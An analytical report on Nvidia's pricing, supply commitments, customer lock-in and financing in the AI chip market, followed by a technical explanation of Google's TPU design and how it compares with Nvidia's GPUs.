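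Nvidia seems to charge less than its customers would pay, so it may be able to pass on some of any increase in its costs. A seller that had already raised its price until demand matched supply would have to absorb the increase. If customers want $100 billion more of Nvidia's products at current prices than it can make, it could charge more and still sell everything. Nvidia also rations its chips partly by means other than price. Kress said in November that all customers pay the same prices, and that scarce chips go mainly to those with data centres and financing ready. Rising rental prices for Nvidia's GPUs also suggest that buyers would pay more.

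This gives Nvidia room to pass on the cost of memory. In the example, a seller with a fixed supply of 100 chips and a long queue of buyers could sell them all at $125 each and earn $9,375, 25% more than before memory prices rose. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. On the November call, Kress said she was confident in Nvidia's pricing but did not rule out adjusting prices in response to competition.

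The lower margin will not stop Nvidia's profits from growing either. Its results and forecasts imply sales of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 and, after growth of 75%, about $741 billion in fiscal 2028. At a margin of 72.5%, gross profit would rise from about $313 billion to $537 billion. A margin of 75% would add another $19 billion, far less than the roughly $77 billion of gross profit Nvidia would lose if its sales grew by 50% instead of 75%.

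### How Nvidia reserves parts

To grow this fast, Nvidia has to order parts long before it sells the finished chips. Its purchase commitments grew from $279 billion in August 2026 to $390 billion in November. These are promises to buy parts, most of which do not exist yet, although *Nvidia's $390 Billion Memory Stockpile Deepens Apple's Margin Crisis Through 2027* (Scott, 2026) calls them a memory stockpile. Nvidia's inventory was worth $31.6 billion in July.

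At the sales and margin Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028, it would spend about $204 billion that year on supplying its products. The commitments would cover nearly two years at that rate. They may be spread over a longer period, since Kress said that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Nvidia's quarterly report to the American securities regulator should give more detail. The company usually files it on the day it announces its results, but this time it said the report would follow in "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

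Suppliers want commitments because new factories are expensive and take years to build. A memory maker that expands without one risks having too much capacity if demand falls. Nvidia takes on much of that risk when it promises to buy the output, and in return the supplier reserves capacity for it. Sometimes Nvidia also pays a deposit, which helps fund construction.

A purchase commitment can fix the quantity without fixing the price, in which case Nvidia still pays more when the market price rises. Its falling margin suggests that at least some of its memory contracts work this way, or that it signed them after prices had already risen. Higher prices also increase the dollar value of a commitment to buy the same amount of memory, so an increase of $111 billion in commitments over three months does not mean that Nvidia has secured 40% more parts.

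### Do the commitments keep parts from rivals?

Martin argues that Nvidia's financial strength contributes to the shortages. Scott argues that Nvidia's memory purchases hurt Apple, which needs memory for phones and computers. Smaller chip designers are probably worse off than Apple, because they have less money for deposits and are less certain they can sell their chips.

Nvidia's commitments can also increase supply over several years. Suppose Nvidia takes 65% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and its rivals share the other 35%. If Nvidia's orders persuade suppliers to double their capacity, and Nvidia's share rises to 75%, its rivals get 25% of twice as much, enough to package 43% more chips than before. Whether Nvidia's commitments hold its rivals back therefore depends on how much of the new capacity suppliers would have built anyway.

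Nvidia seems to be using parts about as fast as it gets them, so there is little sign that it is buying them just to keep them from others. Its inventory grew by almost half in the six months to July 2026, but its sales grew nearly as fast. In January it held enough inventory to cover about 114 days of supply costs at the rate of the quarter just ended, and in July about 119 days.

Nvidia can still protect its markup by reserving memory and packaging capacity for its own use. A cloud company can replace some of its GPUs with another chip only if that chip's maker has enough of both. Large rivals can respond by signing long contracts of their own, as Google and Broadcom have done for TPUs. A shortage is harder on a newcomer, which may have a good design and willing customers but no reserved capacity.

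### What happens if demand falls

Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chip is a small-scale example of what can go wrong. Less than half of it was for inventory, and most of the rest was for parts Nvidia had already agreed to buy. The charge cut that quarter's gross margin by about ten percentage points. Nvidia later recovered $180 million.

A general fall in demand could cost much more. If Nvidia had to write off a tenth of its $390 billion of commitments, the charge would be $39 billion. That would take nine percentage points off the full-year margin in fiscal 2028 if sales were no higher than in fiscal 2027. Nvidia could afford it, since its operating income was $77.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026 alone. Writing off half would cost $195 billion, or about two and a half quarters of operating income at that rate.

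The loss would depend on whether Nvidia could reuse or sell what it had committed to buy. It might use reserved factory capacity for a later chip, but memory built for one generation may not fit the next. Spare memory would be hard to sell in a slump, because other buyers would also be cutting orders and prices would probably be falling. If Nvidia had agreed to fixed prices near the peak, it would then be paying more for memory than rivals that had waited.

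The commitments could also make Nvidia's prices fall faster. Once Nvidia has to pay for a part even if it goes unused, that part no longer adds to the cost of making one more chip. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25, of which $20 is for parts Nvidia must buy anyway. Finishing the chip adds only $5 in costs, so selling it for $20, which is less than its full cost, would still leave Nvidia $15 better off than leaving the parts unused. In a slump, Nvidia would therefore have a reason to cut prices far below what today's margins suggest.

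If demand for AI computing fell sharply, neoclouds would have trouble paying their bills just as Nvidia was trying to sell the chips it had bought parts for. Nvidia would also face losses from its customers. According to East Money's transcript, it has given $118 billion in conditional guarantees, including some for neoclouds. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

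## Why buyers stay with Nvidia

Nvidia's best chip is no longer clearly faster than AMD's, yet most buyers still choose Nvidia and pay about four times what its products cost to supply. The buyers' software already runs on Nvidia's GPUs, which are available in every large cloud. Nvidia also sells complete racks, releases a new generation almost every year and helps some customers finance their data centres. Despite these advantages, it seems to charge less than it could.

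### AMD has caught up on paper

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the fastest data-centre GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released each year from 2017 to 2025. The table lists the chips the MIT team chose and their memory in gigabytes.

| Year | Nvidia | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | V100 (16) | MI25 (16) | none |
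| 2018 | V100 (32) | MI60 (32) | none |
| 2019 | V100S (32) | none | none |
| 2020 | A100 (80) | MI100 (32) | none |
| 2021 | A100X (80) | MI250X (128) | none |
| 2022 | H100 (80) | MI210 (64) | Flex 170 (16) |
| 2023 | H100 (94) | MI300X (192) | Max 1550 (128) |
| 2024 | B200 (192) | MI325X (256) | Flex 170V (16) |
| 2025 | B300 (270) | MI355X (288) | none |

In 2017 Nvidia's chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia had just added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices directly. AMD added similar circuits in 2020 and Intel in 2022. By 2025 AMD's chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's. Intel roughly matched Nvidia's H100 in 2023, but its 2024 chip, a more general-purpose product, fell far behind.

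AMD's 2025 chip draws 1.27 times as much power as Nvidia's B300, so it does about 12% less 16-bit arithmetic per watt, which matters to buyers who are short of electricity. Nvidia usually still leads when each chip runs at its fastest precision, which today uses very few bits per number, though AMD is closing that gap. AMD's chip is 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic, but that is mainly useful for scientific simulations.

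Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that the gap has narrowed, but not enough to threaten Nvidia's position or to justify investing in other hardware and software. Their data clearly show the narrowing but are weaker evidence about the market, because they cover the peak speeds of single chips, not prices. A chip that is 12% faster could win many customers if it were also much cheaper and just as easy to use.

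### CUDA and the cost of rewriting software

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and it includes libraries of routines that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for each generation of chip. Most AI developers never write CUDA code themselves, because they use a framework such as PyTorch that calls these routines for them. On another company's chip, the framework has to call different routines, and someone has to write any that are missing and speed up any that are slow. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge AMD's ROCm and Intel's oneAPI to be less efficient than CUDA, less widely used and less well supported by outside frameworks, though they cite other research for this and did not test software themselves.

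Software can matter far more than a small difference in peak speed. *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), compares the output of B300 GPUs running the same model with different software. Each GPU produced about 1,000 tokens a second without three recent techniques, 8,000 with two of them and 14,000 with all three. The techniques spread the model over many GPUs, use separate GPUs for reading prompts and for writing answers, and predict several tokens at once. Other chips can use these techniques too, but only after engineers have made them work well on those chips.

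The cost of switching is mostly fixed, so it is a bigger burden for small buyers than for large ones. Suppose that moving a company's software to a new chip takes 100 engineers one year and costs $100 million. A company that needs 2,000 GPUs at $35,000 each would spend $70 million on chips, which is less than the cost of the move. A company that needs a million GPUs would spend $35 billion, and the move would add only 0.3%.

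Large buyers lose more money from delay than they spend on engineers. Kress estimated in November that a one-gigawatt data centre could bring in nearly $50 billion a year, so opening it a quarter earlier could be worth more than $10 billion, according to CFi.CN's report on the earnings call. If new software delayed such a site by three months, the lost revenue would be a hundred times the engineers' pay in the example.

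AI coding agents should reduce both costs. They are well suited to moving a routine to another chip, because a program can check that the new version gives the same results and measure its speed. Nishball and colleagues report that agents now finish tasks in minutes, for a few dollars, that used to take tens of hours of staff time. If agents cut the cost of switching by 90%, the small buyer in the example would pay $10 million to switch, and a rival's equally good chip would have to be only about 14% cheaper to be worth switching to.

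It is less clear how much of this saving buyers can already get. The tasks that Nishball and colleagues describe are mostly charts, dashboards and financial models, which are much easier to get right than software that runs across thousands of chips. Some faults appear only after a large cluster has run for days, and agents cannot shorten that wait by writing code faster. Nvidia's engineers also use AI tools, so CUDA will keep improving while others try to catch up.

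The largest AI developers have already done much of the work needed to use more than one kind of chip. Anthropic, for example, has tuned its software for both Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. CUDA is a bigger obstacle to switching for companies that run many different programs and have few engineers who know how to tune them.

### Racks joined by NVLink

NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, lets each of the 72 GPUs in a standard rack exchange data with any other much faster than over an ordinary network. This helps because the largest models do not fit on one GPU. Many of them also send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts, which sit on different GPUs. If the connections are slow, the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data.

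SemiAnalysis tested GB300 racks, which combine B300 GPUs with Nvidia's own processors. According to Nishball and colleagues, the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as many tokens per GPU as the best H100 setup at 8-bit precision, and 32 times as many when it used 4-bit numbers. Each GPU cost only about 70% more to own and run, so tokens cost roughly a tenth as much even at 8 bits. The B300's peak 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times the H100's, so most of the gain must have come from the connections, the memory and better software, though the test does not separate their effects.

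A customer cannot replace a single GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks with an AMD chip, so a rival has to offer a whole rack with its own connections, cooling and software. Nvidia is on its third generation of these racks, and its customers are getting quicker at installing them. Kerravala notes that hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into use in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. A company that changed supplier would lose some of the benefit of that experience.

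Racks also let Nvidia sell a larger part of each data centre. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) put its potential revenue per gigawatt at $18 billion for the H100 generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The Vera Rubin figure includes ordinary processors, several kinds of network, and chips from Groq that produce tokens very quickly for each user.

Other companies can also build such systems. AMD announced its own 72-GPU rack, Helios, in 2025, and Google has connected TPUs in large groups for years. Hyperscalers have the engineers to design much of the network outside the rack. Smaller cloud companies usually prefer to buy the whole system from Nvidia.

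### A new generation almost every year

Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, in 2028. A rival has to design its chip to beat one that Nvidia has not yet released. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip that arrives a year late competes with Nvidia chips 1.6 times as fast as its designers expected, or 2.6 times as fast if it is two years late. On the August call, an analyst brought up OpenAI's claim that its new chip, Jalapeño, was better than Blackwell, but Nvidia had started shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, earlier that month.

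CUDA makes each new generation of Nvidia chips easier to adopt, because old programs still run on it. Engineers have to retune the programs to get the full speed, but they don't have to rewrite them from scratch.

The yearly schedule is less of an advantage where memory limits speed, as it often does when a model is writing text. Memory speed on Nvidia's GPUs doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so a chip a year late would be about 23% behind. Rivals can also buy HBM from the same three companies as Nvidia, if they can get enough of it.

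### GPUs that any cloud can rent out

In Nvidia's results for the quarter to April 2026, Huang called the company's products the only platform that runs in every cloud. A company whose software runs on Nvidia GPUs can therefore move to another cloud if it finds a better price or needs more capacity. Developers also have good reason to learn CUDA, since they can use it almost anywhere.

This also helps the companies that own the chips. A bank that lends to a neocloud wants to know what would happen if the main tenant stopped paying. Many AI companies could take over a cluster of Nvidia GPUs, but far fewer have software ready for a less common chip. The bank may therefore charge less interest on a loan for GPUs, which would make them cheaper to own even if they cost more to buy.

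Customers are renewing contracts for old Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, according to East Money's transcript of the November call. But in a severe shortage, the owner of almost any working accelerator could rent it out. The advantage of owning a popular chip would be clearer in a slump, when customers could choose between chips.

Nvidia expected neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. Customers other than hyperscalers provided $47 billion, or 44%, of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. Huang said such customers do not buy custom chips and need someone to supply the whole system. His claim overstates their dependence, since the group includes frontier labs that have begun to build their own data centres and neoclouds that rent capacity to hyperscalers.

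A hyperscaler running its own services does not need its chips to be available elsewhere, and neither does a lab with a long contract at one cloud. These are among the largest buyers, and they can choose a less common chip if it is cheap enough.

### Nvidia's help with financing

Nvidia also uses its money and credit to help customers build data centres. The main commitments it had disclosed by August 2026 were:

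| Type of support | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investments in frontier labs | nearly $50 billion |
| Further investments promised to AI developers, financiers and other private companies | $25 billion |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's site in Ohio | up to $105 billion |
| Guarantees for neoclouds' leases | up to $3.5 billion |
| Promises to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others | $20 billion |

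The Ohio agreement ties a customer to Nvidia most directly. Nvidia (2026) disclosed in its quarterly report that it would cover part of the rent and power payments if OpenAI defaulted. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. It will have 4.25 gigawatts of capacity in nine phases, and the first guarantee should start in fiscal 2029. At $40 billion a gigawatt, filling the site once would bring Nvidia about $170 billion in sales. The leases last long enough for OpenAI to replace the hardware several times.

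Nvidia supports neoclouds by promising to rent part of their capacity if nobody else does. The promise reassures lenders, and in exchange for it Nvidia takes a share of the rental revenue above the guaranteed minimum. It has also arranged for six investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to set up financing platforms that should raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

Such support can work like a price cut. Suppose a neocloud borrows $100 to buy a chip and repays the loan over five years. At 12% interest, it pays $27.74 a year. If Nvidia's backing lowers the rate to 7%, it pays $24.39, or 12% less. A rival that offered no backing would have to cut its price by 12% to match. The guarantees for buildings work the same way, but the saving is on rent.

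Nvidia expects the labs it supports in these ways to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. Some investors see this as a sign of weaker customers. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that Nvidia owns $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips, and points out that Nvidia's average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days. But Nvidia attributes the delay to longer payment terms on large orders from customers with good credit ratings, so the delay is not good evidence that buyers are short of money.

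Financing keeps buyers with Nvidia less reliably than software does. Hyperscalers can borrow cheaply without Nvidia, and the Ohio guarantees end if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing their own chips, even though Nvidia has invested in them. Google could offer similar support to customers who choose TPUs.

### Nvidia seems to charge less than it could

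In May 2026 Nishball and colleagues estimated that computing equipment would cost $38.1 per watt of capacity with Vera Rubin, only 2% more than the $37.4 for the GB300. Vera Rubin does more than twice as much computing per watt, and chip companies usually raise the price per watt when a new generation is more efficient.

Nishball and colleagues also conclude that Nvidia could raise the price of its servers by about 40% and still leave a good deal for both neoclouds and their customers. A neocloud would have to charge $4.92 an hour for a Vera Rubin GPU to earn the same yearly return as on a GB300, about 15.6%. At that price, its customers would pay 60% less than on a GB300 for the same amount of computing at peak speed. If they paid the same for that computing as on a GB300, the new GPU would rent for $12.25 an hour.

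With costs unchanged, a 40% price increase would raise a 75% margin to 82%. If Nvidia had lost no sales, the increase would have added about $8 billion to Vera Rubin's revenue of nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October. The $12.25 ceiling is probably too high for some uses, because it assumes that buyers care only about peak speed. But the orders that Nvidia cannot fill also suggest that its prices are too low.

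Part of the explanation may be that prices adjust slowly. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia expected customers to keep paying less each year for a given amount of computing, but then AI agents suddenly made computing more valuable. By August, Nvidia had arranged price increases that take effect in the quarter ending in April 2027, so some of the gap that SemiAnalysis found in May could disappear.

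### Would higher prices drive customers away?

Nvidia may also be holding prices down so that fewer customers design their own chips. Even a fairly small loss of future sales could make a price increase a mistake. Suppose a chip costs $25 to supply and sells for $100, and Nvidia could charge $140 for one year without losing any sales that year. It would make an extra $40 on each chip. But if the increase led customers to buy 14% fewer chips in each of the next four years, Nvidia would lose $42 of later profit for every chip it sold at the higher price.

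Keeping prices low to retain customers would matter most with hyperscalers and frontier labs, which buy enough chips to justify designing their own. The problem with this explanation is that Nvidia's fourfold markup already gives them a strong reason to do so, and several have started. They also could not switch quickly, because rival chips need the same scarce memory and factory capacity. In August, Huang said he was certain that the labs would keep using Nvidia for a long time, and that many custom chips were suited only to running finished models in one cloud. If he was right, Nvidia has less need to keep prices low, though a chief executive is unlikely to tell investors that he fears losing his largest customers.

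### Antitrust risk

Nishball and colleagues suggest that Nvidia also wants to avoid trouble with competition authorities. A large price increase during a shortage would draw attention to its power over the market. But American law allows a monopolist to charge a high price, and although European Union law forbids unfair prices, regulators rarely bring such cases.

Regulators more often object to how a dominant company treats its customers and rivals than to high prices. In September 2025, for example, China's antitrust authority preliminarily found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips, as American export rules required. The authority said this broke the terms on which it had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

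Antitrust risk is therefore a better explanation for charging customers similar prices than for charging them all too little. It also fits poorly with the Ohio agreement, because regulators are more likely to look into a contract that keeps rivals' chips out of a data centre than into a high price. Nvidia could raise prices quietly on memory, since the processor memory in Vera Rubin comes in removable modules that it can price separately. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia could pay about $10 a gigabyte and earn a 60% margin, which would mean charging $25.

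### Coase's argument about durable goods

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling something durable competes with its own future sales. Suppose ten buyers would each pay $100 for a chip, ten others would pay $60, and each chip costs $25 to make. The seller makes $750 if it charges $100 and sells only to the first group, and $700 if it charges $60 and sells to everyone, so it would prefer to charge $100. But once it has sold those ten chips, it can make another $350 by cutting the price to $60 for the rest. Buyers who expect the cut will wait, unless the delay costs them more than the $40 they would save. The seller may then have to charge much less than $100 from the start.

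*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) applies this problem to the whole chain of companies that supply AI, including chipmakers. Nvidia's yearly releases seem to make it worse, because each new generation reduces the value of the last. A buyer who expects a much better chip next year should pay less for one today.

At present, though, few buyers would gain by waiting for a price cut. Huang put the full cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $60 billion, and Kress estimated that it could bring in nearly $50 billion a year. No likely price cut would make up for a year of lost revenue. Older chips do not seem to be holding the price down either, since Vera Rubin costs 60% less than the GB300 for the same peak computing. Coase's argument therefore explains little of the current underpricing.

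The problem Coase described would matter more if demand fell. Buyers could then wait for a discount or rent idle older GPUs, and either choice would force Nvidia to charge less for new ones. Coase suggested that the monopolist rent out its product instead of selling it, because it would then bear the loss itself if it later cut the price. Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds are a small step in that direction.

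### What Nvidia says about its prices

According to Kress, Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and ships first to those ready to install the chips. For customers with weak credit ratings, Nvidia checks whether anyone has agreed to buy their computing capacity. SemiAnalysis likewise found that GPU prices were similar for all customers. But in its survey of cloud companies, neoclouds paid up to twice as much as hyperscalers for one Nvidia networking switch. In a comparison of two similar clusters, the neocloud paid 94% more for networking, which raised the total cost of its cluster by about 10%.

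Customers' real costs also differ because Nvidia guarantees only some of their leases. It can use these guarantees to keep a customer that might otherwise leave, without lowering GPU prices for everyone else.

Kress has not ruled out changing prices in response to competition. For now Nvidia is raising them, though not by enough to bring its margin back to 75%.

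## How Google's TPUs work and how they perform against GPUs

Google has designed its own AI chips for more than a decade. The newest one on general sale, Ironwood, is nearly as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra at 8-bit arithmetic but has less memory. Nvidia's Vera Rubin is much faster per chip than any TPU Google has announced. But Google links more than 9,000 TPUs directly to one another, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs. In a detailed outside test, Ironwood produced slightly more text per chip than Blackwell when serving many users at once. In most other settings, it produced no more than Blackwell.

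### The systolic array

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of cells that each hold one of the model's weights. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right in each clock cycle, while partial sums move down. Each cell multiplies the incoming input by the cell's weight and adds the product to the sum arriving from above.

For example, a grid of four cells might have weights w₁₁ and w₁₂ in the top row, weights w₂₁ and w₂₂ in the bottom row, and two inputs, x₁ and x₂.

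- In the first cycle, x₁ enters the top-left cell, which sends x₁w₁₁ down and x₁ to the right.
- In the second cycle, x₂ enters the bottom-left cell, which adds x₂w₂₁ and so finishes the first result, x₁w₁₁ + x₂w₂₁. The top-right cell computes x₁w₁₂ at the same time.
- In the third cycle, the bottom-right cell adds x₂w₂₂ and finishes the second result.

The next pair of inputs can follow one cycle behind, so all four cells soon have work in every cycle.

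A grid with n rows and n columns does n² multiplications per cycle but reads only n new inputs. Each of Ironwood's four arrays has 256 rows and 256 columns for 16-bit numbers, so it does 65,536 multiplications per cycle and uses every input 256 times. Reusing inputs saves power because fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first TPU, which Google announced in 2016, did 30 times as much work per watt as the GPUs of its day. But Nvidia had not yet added tensor cores to its GPUs.

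A GPU divides the same arithmetic among many smaller units. Blackwell Ultra has 640 tensor cores spread over 160 processors, according to Nvidia. Because each unit works on a smaller block, the chip has to read data more often for the same number of multiplications. Nvidia has reduced this extra reading by putting 256 kilobytes of extra memory beside each processor's tensor cores and letting pairs of processors share inputs.

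The TPU's large grid wastes work when a matrix is too small to fill it, because the compiler pads the matrix with zeros and some cells do nothing but multiply those zeros. If a matrix is d numbers wide, and d is at most 256, padding limits useful work to d/256 of the grid's peak speed. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, SemiAnalysis, 2026) applies this to attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B uses a width of 128 in this step, which limits Ironwood to 50% of its peak, and OpenAI's gpt-oss uses 64, which limits it to 25%. A GPU runs both widths at close to full speed.

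The limit applies only to attention, because the other matrices in these models are much wider. If attention makes up a fifth of a model's arithmetic, running it at half speed makes the whole model take 20% longer. Google can avoid the problem in its own models by choosing widths that suit its chips, but a customer running someone else's model can't change the widths.

### Memory managed by the compiler

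Ironwood has 128 megabytes of fast memory on the chip itself, between the arrays and the HBM. Before a program runs, Google's compiler, XLA, schedules when each block of data will move between the HBM and this memory. While the arrays work on one block, a separate unit fetches the next.

GPU programmers can also manage some of the on-chip memory directly, but a GPU has a large shared cache that automatically keeps recently used data nearby. Its hardware switches between many small tasks, so a processor can work on one task while another waits for data. A TPU saves the space and power this circuitry would need, and its timing is more predictable.

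The disadvantage is that the compiler has to know the size of each piece of work in advance, and with language models that size is often unknown. The number of users changes from moment to moment, and mixture-of-experts models send a different number of tokens to each expert. Ibarra and colleagues describe how software set up for hundreds of requests did unnecessary work when only four were active. One round of tuning for small numbers of requests raised output by 23%. In another test, on a very small model, changing the size of the blocks that the chip loads and computes raised output by 49%. Google's engineers and their partners spent hundreds of hours tuning the first large open model for its new software.

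TPUs also contain SparseCores, small processors for irregular work such as looking up scattered entries in a table. They account for only about 5% of the chip's area and power. Engineers now use them to sort tokens by expert while the main arrays keep multiplying.

Google has made TPUs easier to program, mainly through TorchTPU, which runs ordinary PyTorch code on them. But developers who want the highest speed still need routines written for TPUs, just as they need CUDA routines on Nvidia's chips.

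### Links and optical switches

Each Ironwood chip links directly to six neighbours: left and right, front and back, above and below. The links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, so the chips form rings in all three directions. Engineers call this shape a 3D torus. A pod, Google's name for a group of TPUs joined this way, can hold 9,216 Ironwood chips.

This layout suits training. After each step, the chips must add up the corrections each has calculated for the model's weights. They can do this by passing partial sums around a ring, so each chip sends data only to its neighbours. The routing circuits are part of the TPU, so Google needs no separate electronic switches between the chips.

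A torus is less suitable when any chip may need to send data to any other. According to Jouppi and colleagues, 76.8 trillion bytes a second can cross from one half of an Ironwood pod to the other, or about 17 billion for each of the 4,608 chips in a half. In a rack of Blackwell Ultra GPUs, each GPU can send 900 billion bytes a second to any part of the rack, and the network outside the rack provides 100 billion per GPU. A TPU's six links to its neighbours together carry 600 billion bytes a second, so the TPU design works best when engineers can keep most of the traffic between neighbours.

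Google builds a pod from cubes of 64 chips, arranged 4 × 4 × 4, and each cube fits in one rack. Copper cables connect the chips inside a cube, and 96 optical fibres connect the cube to 48 optical switches. These switches use tiny mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another and can change the connections in milliseconds, so the software can join any free cubes into a torus, wherever they are in the building.

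The switches are most useful when something breaks. Every four TPUs depend on one ordinary computer, so a job on 2,048 TPUs needs 512 computers. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all 512 will be working only 60% of the time. But at any moment, only about two of the pod's 144 cubes would contain a failed computer. Four jobs of 2,048 TPUs need 128 cubes, which leaves 16 spares that the switches can use to replace broken cubes.

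Google has dropped the torus layout for TPU 8i, its newest inference chip. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculate that data in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips may need up to 16 hops, the sum of half the length of each ring. The new layout, Boardfly, reduces this to seven by connecting groups of 32 chips directly to one another. Google expects this to cut delays by up to 50% for communication-heavy work, such as running models with many experts.

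### Five generations of training TPUs

The basic design of Google's training TPUs hardly changed between 2017 and 2025. Every generation had two large cores, each with matrix, vector and scalar units. Every generation also used compiler-managed memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and direct links between chips. Google mainly made these parts larger and faster. The table uses figures from Jouppi and colleagues and leaves out the sixth generation, which Google aimed at inference.

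| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | HBM (gigabytes) | Memory speed (trillion bytes a second) | Chips per pod | Peak pod speed (v2 = 1) | Peak speed per watt (v2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 | 0.7 | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | 0.9 | 1,024 | 10 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 | 1.2 | 4,096 | 100 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 96 | 2.8 | 8,960 | 350 | 5.2 |
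| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | 7.3 | 9,216 | 3,600 | 29.3 |

Pod speed grew 3,600-fold because pods have 36 times as many chips, each chip is 50 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, and Ironwood doubles its speed again by using 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers throughout, the growth is 1,800-fold. Jouppi and colleagues give the growth rate as nearly 100% a year, but 3,600-fold growth in eight years is about 180% a year.

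A full Ironwood pod can draw 123 times as much power as a v2 pod, or about 3.4 times as much per chip. Most of the gain in efficiency came with Ironwood, which has 5.6 times the peak speed per watt of v5p. Half of that gain comes from the switch to 8-bit numbers.

The design lasted even though the models changed. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did not exist when Google designed TPU v2. By 2026 transformers made up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs. This is good evidence against the early worry that specialised chips would soon be obsolete. It is weaker evidence about other companies' models, because Google's researchers know which chips they will use when they design a model.

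### Failures during training

In a training run on thousands of chips, a single failure can stop all of them until the software restores a saved copy of the model. Google tracks the effect of such losses with goodput, the share of normal training progress that remains after them. Goodput was 97% for Gemini 1.0 on v4 pods and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several 8,960-chip v5p pods in different data centres. At 93%, a run that should take 93 days takes 100. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google is aiming for more than 97% with TPU 8t, its next training chip.

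Some faulty chips keep running and give wrong answers, which can damage a model without anyone noticing. Ironwood has a built-in test for its matrix arrays that can find such chips before and during use. It also repeats a random sample of vector calculations on different circuits that would otherwise be idle, and compares the answers. Google says this does not slow the chip and has found defective chips that every other test had missed.

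Goodput does not measure how efficiently the chips run during normal training. A system with a goodput of 97% could still leave its arithmetic units idle half the time.

### Ironwood, 8t and 8i against Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin

Google split its eighth generation of TPUs into two chips, 8t for training and 8i for inference. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still described both as "coming soon". The table compares them with Nvidia's two newest generations, using the makers' own figures. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and FP4, FP8 and BF16 are 4-, 8- and 16-bit number formats.

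| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Blackwell Ultra | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 speed (petaflops) | none | 12.6 | 10.1 | 15 | 35 |
| Peak FP8 speed (petaflops) | 4.6 | not listed | not listed | 5 | 17.5 |
| Peak BF16 speed (petaflops) | 2.3 | not listed | not listed | 2.5 | 4 |
| HBM (gigabytes) | 192 | 216 | 288 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory speed (trillion bytes a second) | 7.3 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 8 | 19.2 |
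| Link speed, both directions (trillion bytes a second) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Power per chip | no figure in watts | no figure in watts | no figure in watts | up to 1,400 W | about 2,500 W, whole site |
| Chips per tightly linked group | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 (1,024 active) | 72 | 72 |

Ironwood has 92% of Blackwell Ultra's FP8 speed and 91% of its memory speed. Vera Rubin is far ahead of both chips. It is also 2.8 times as fast as 8t at FP4 and has 2.9 times the memory speed. Nvidia was already shipping Vera Rubin in volume while customers were still waiting for 8t.

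A full 8t pod reaches 121,000 petaflops, 48 times as much as a Vera Rubin rack. Tom's Hardware therefore ranks Nvidia ahead for single chips and Google ahead for whole pods. But Nvidia's customers can also train on many racks at once over an ordinary network. The pod's advantage is that a very large model can run across thousands of chips using only the fast links between them.

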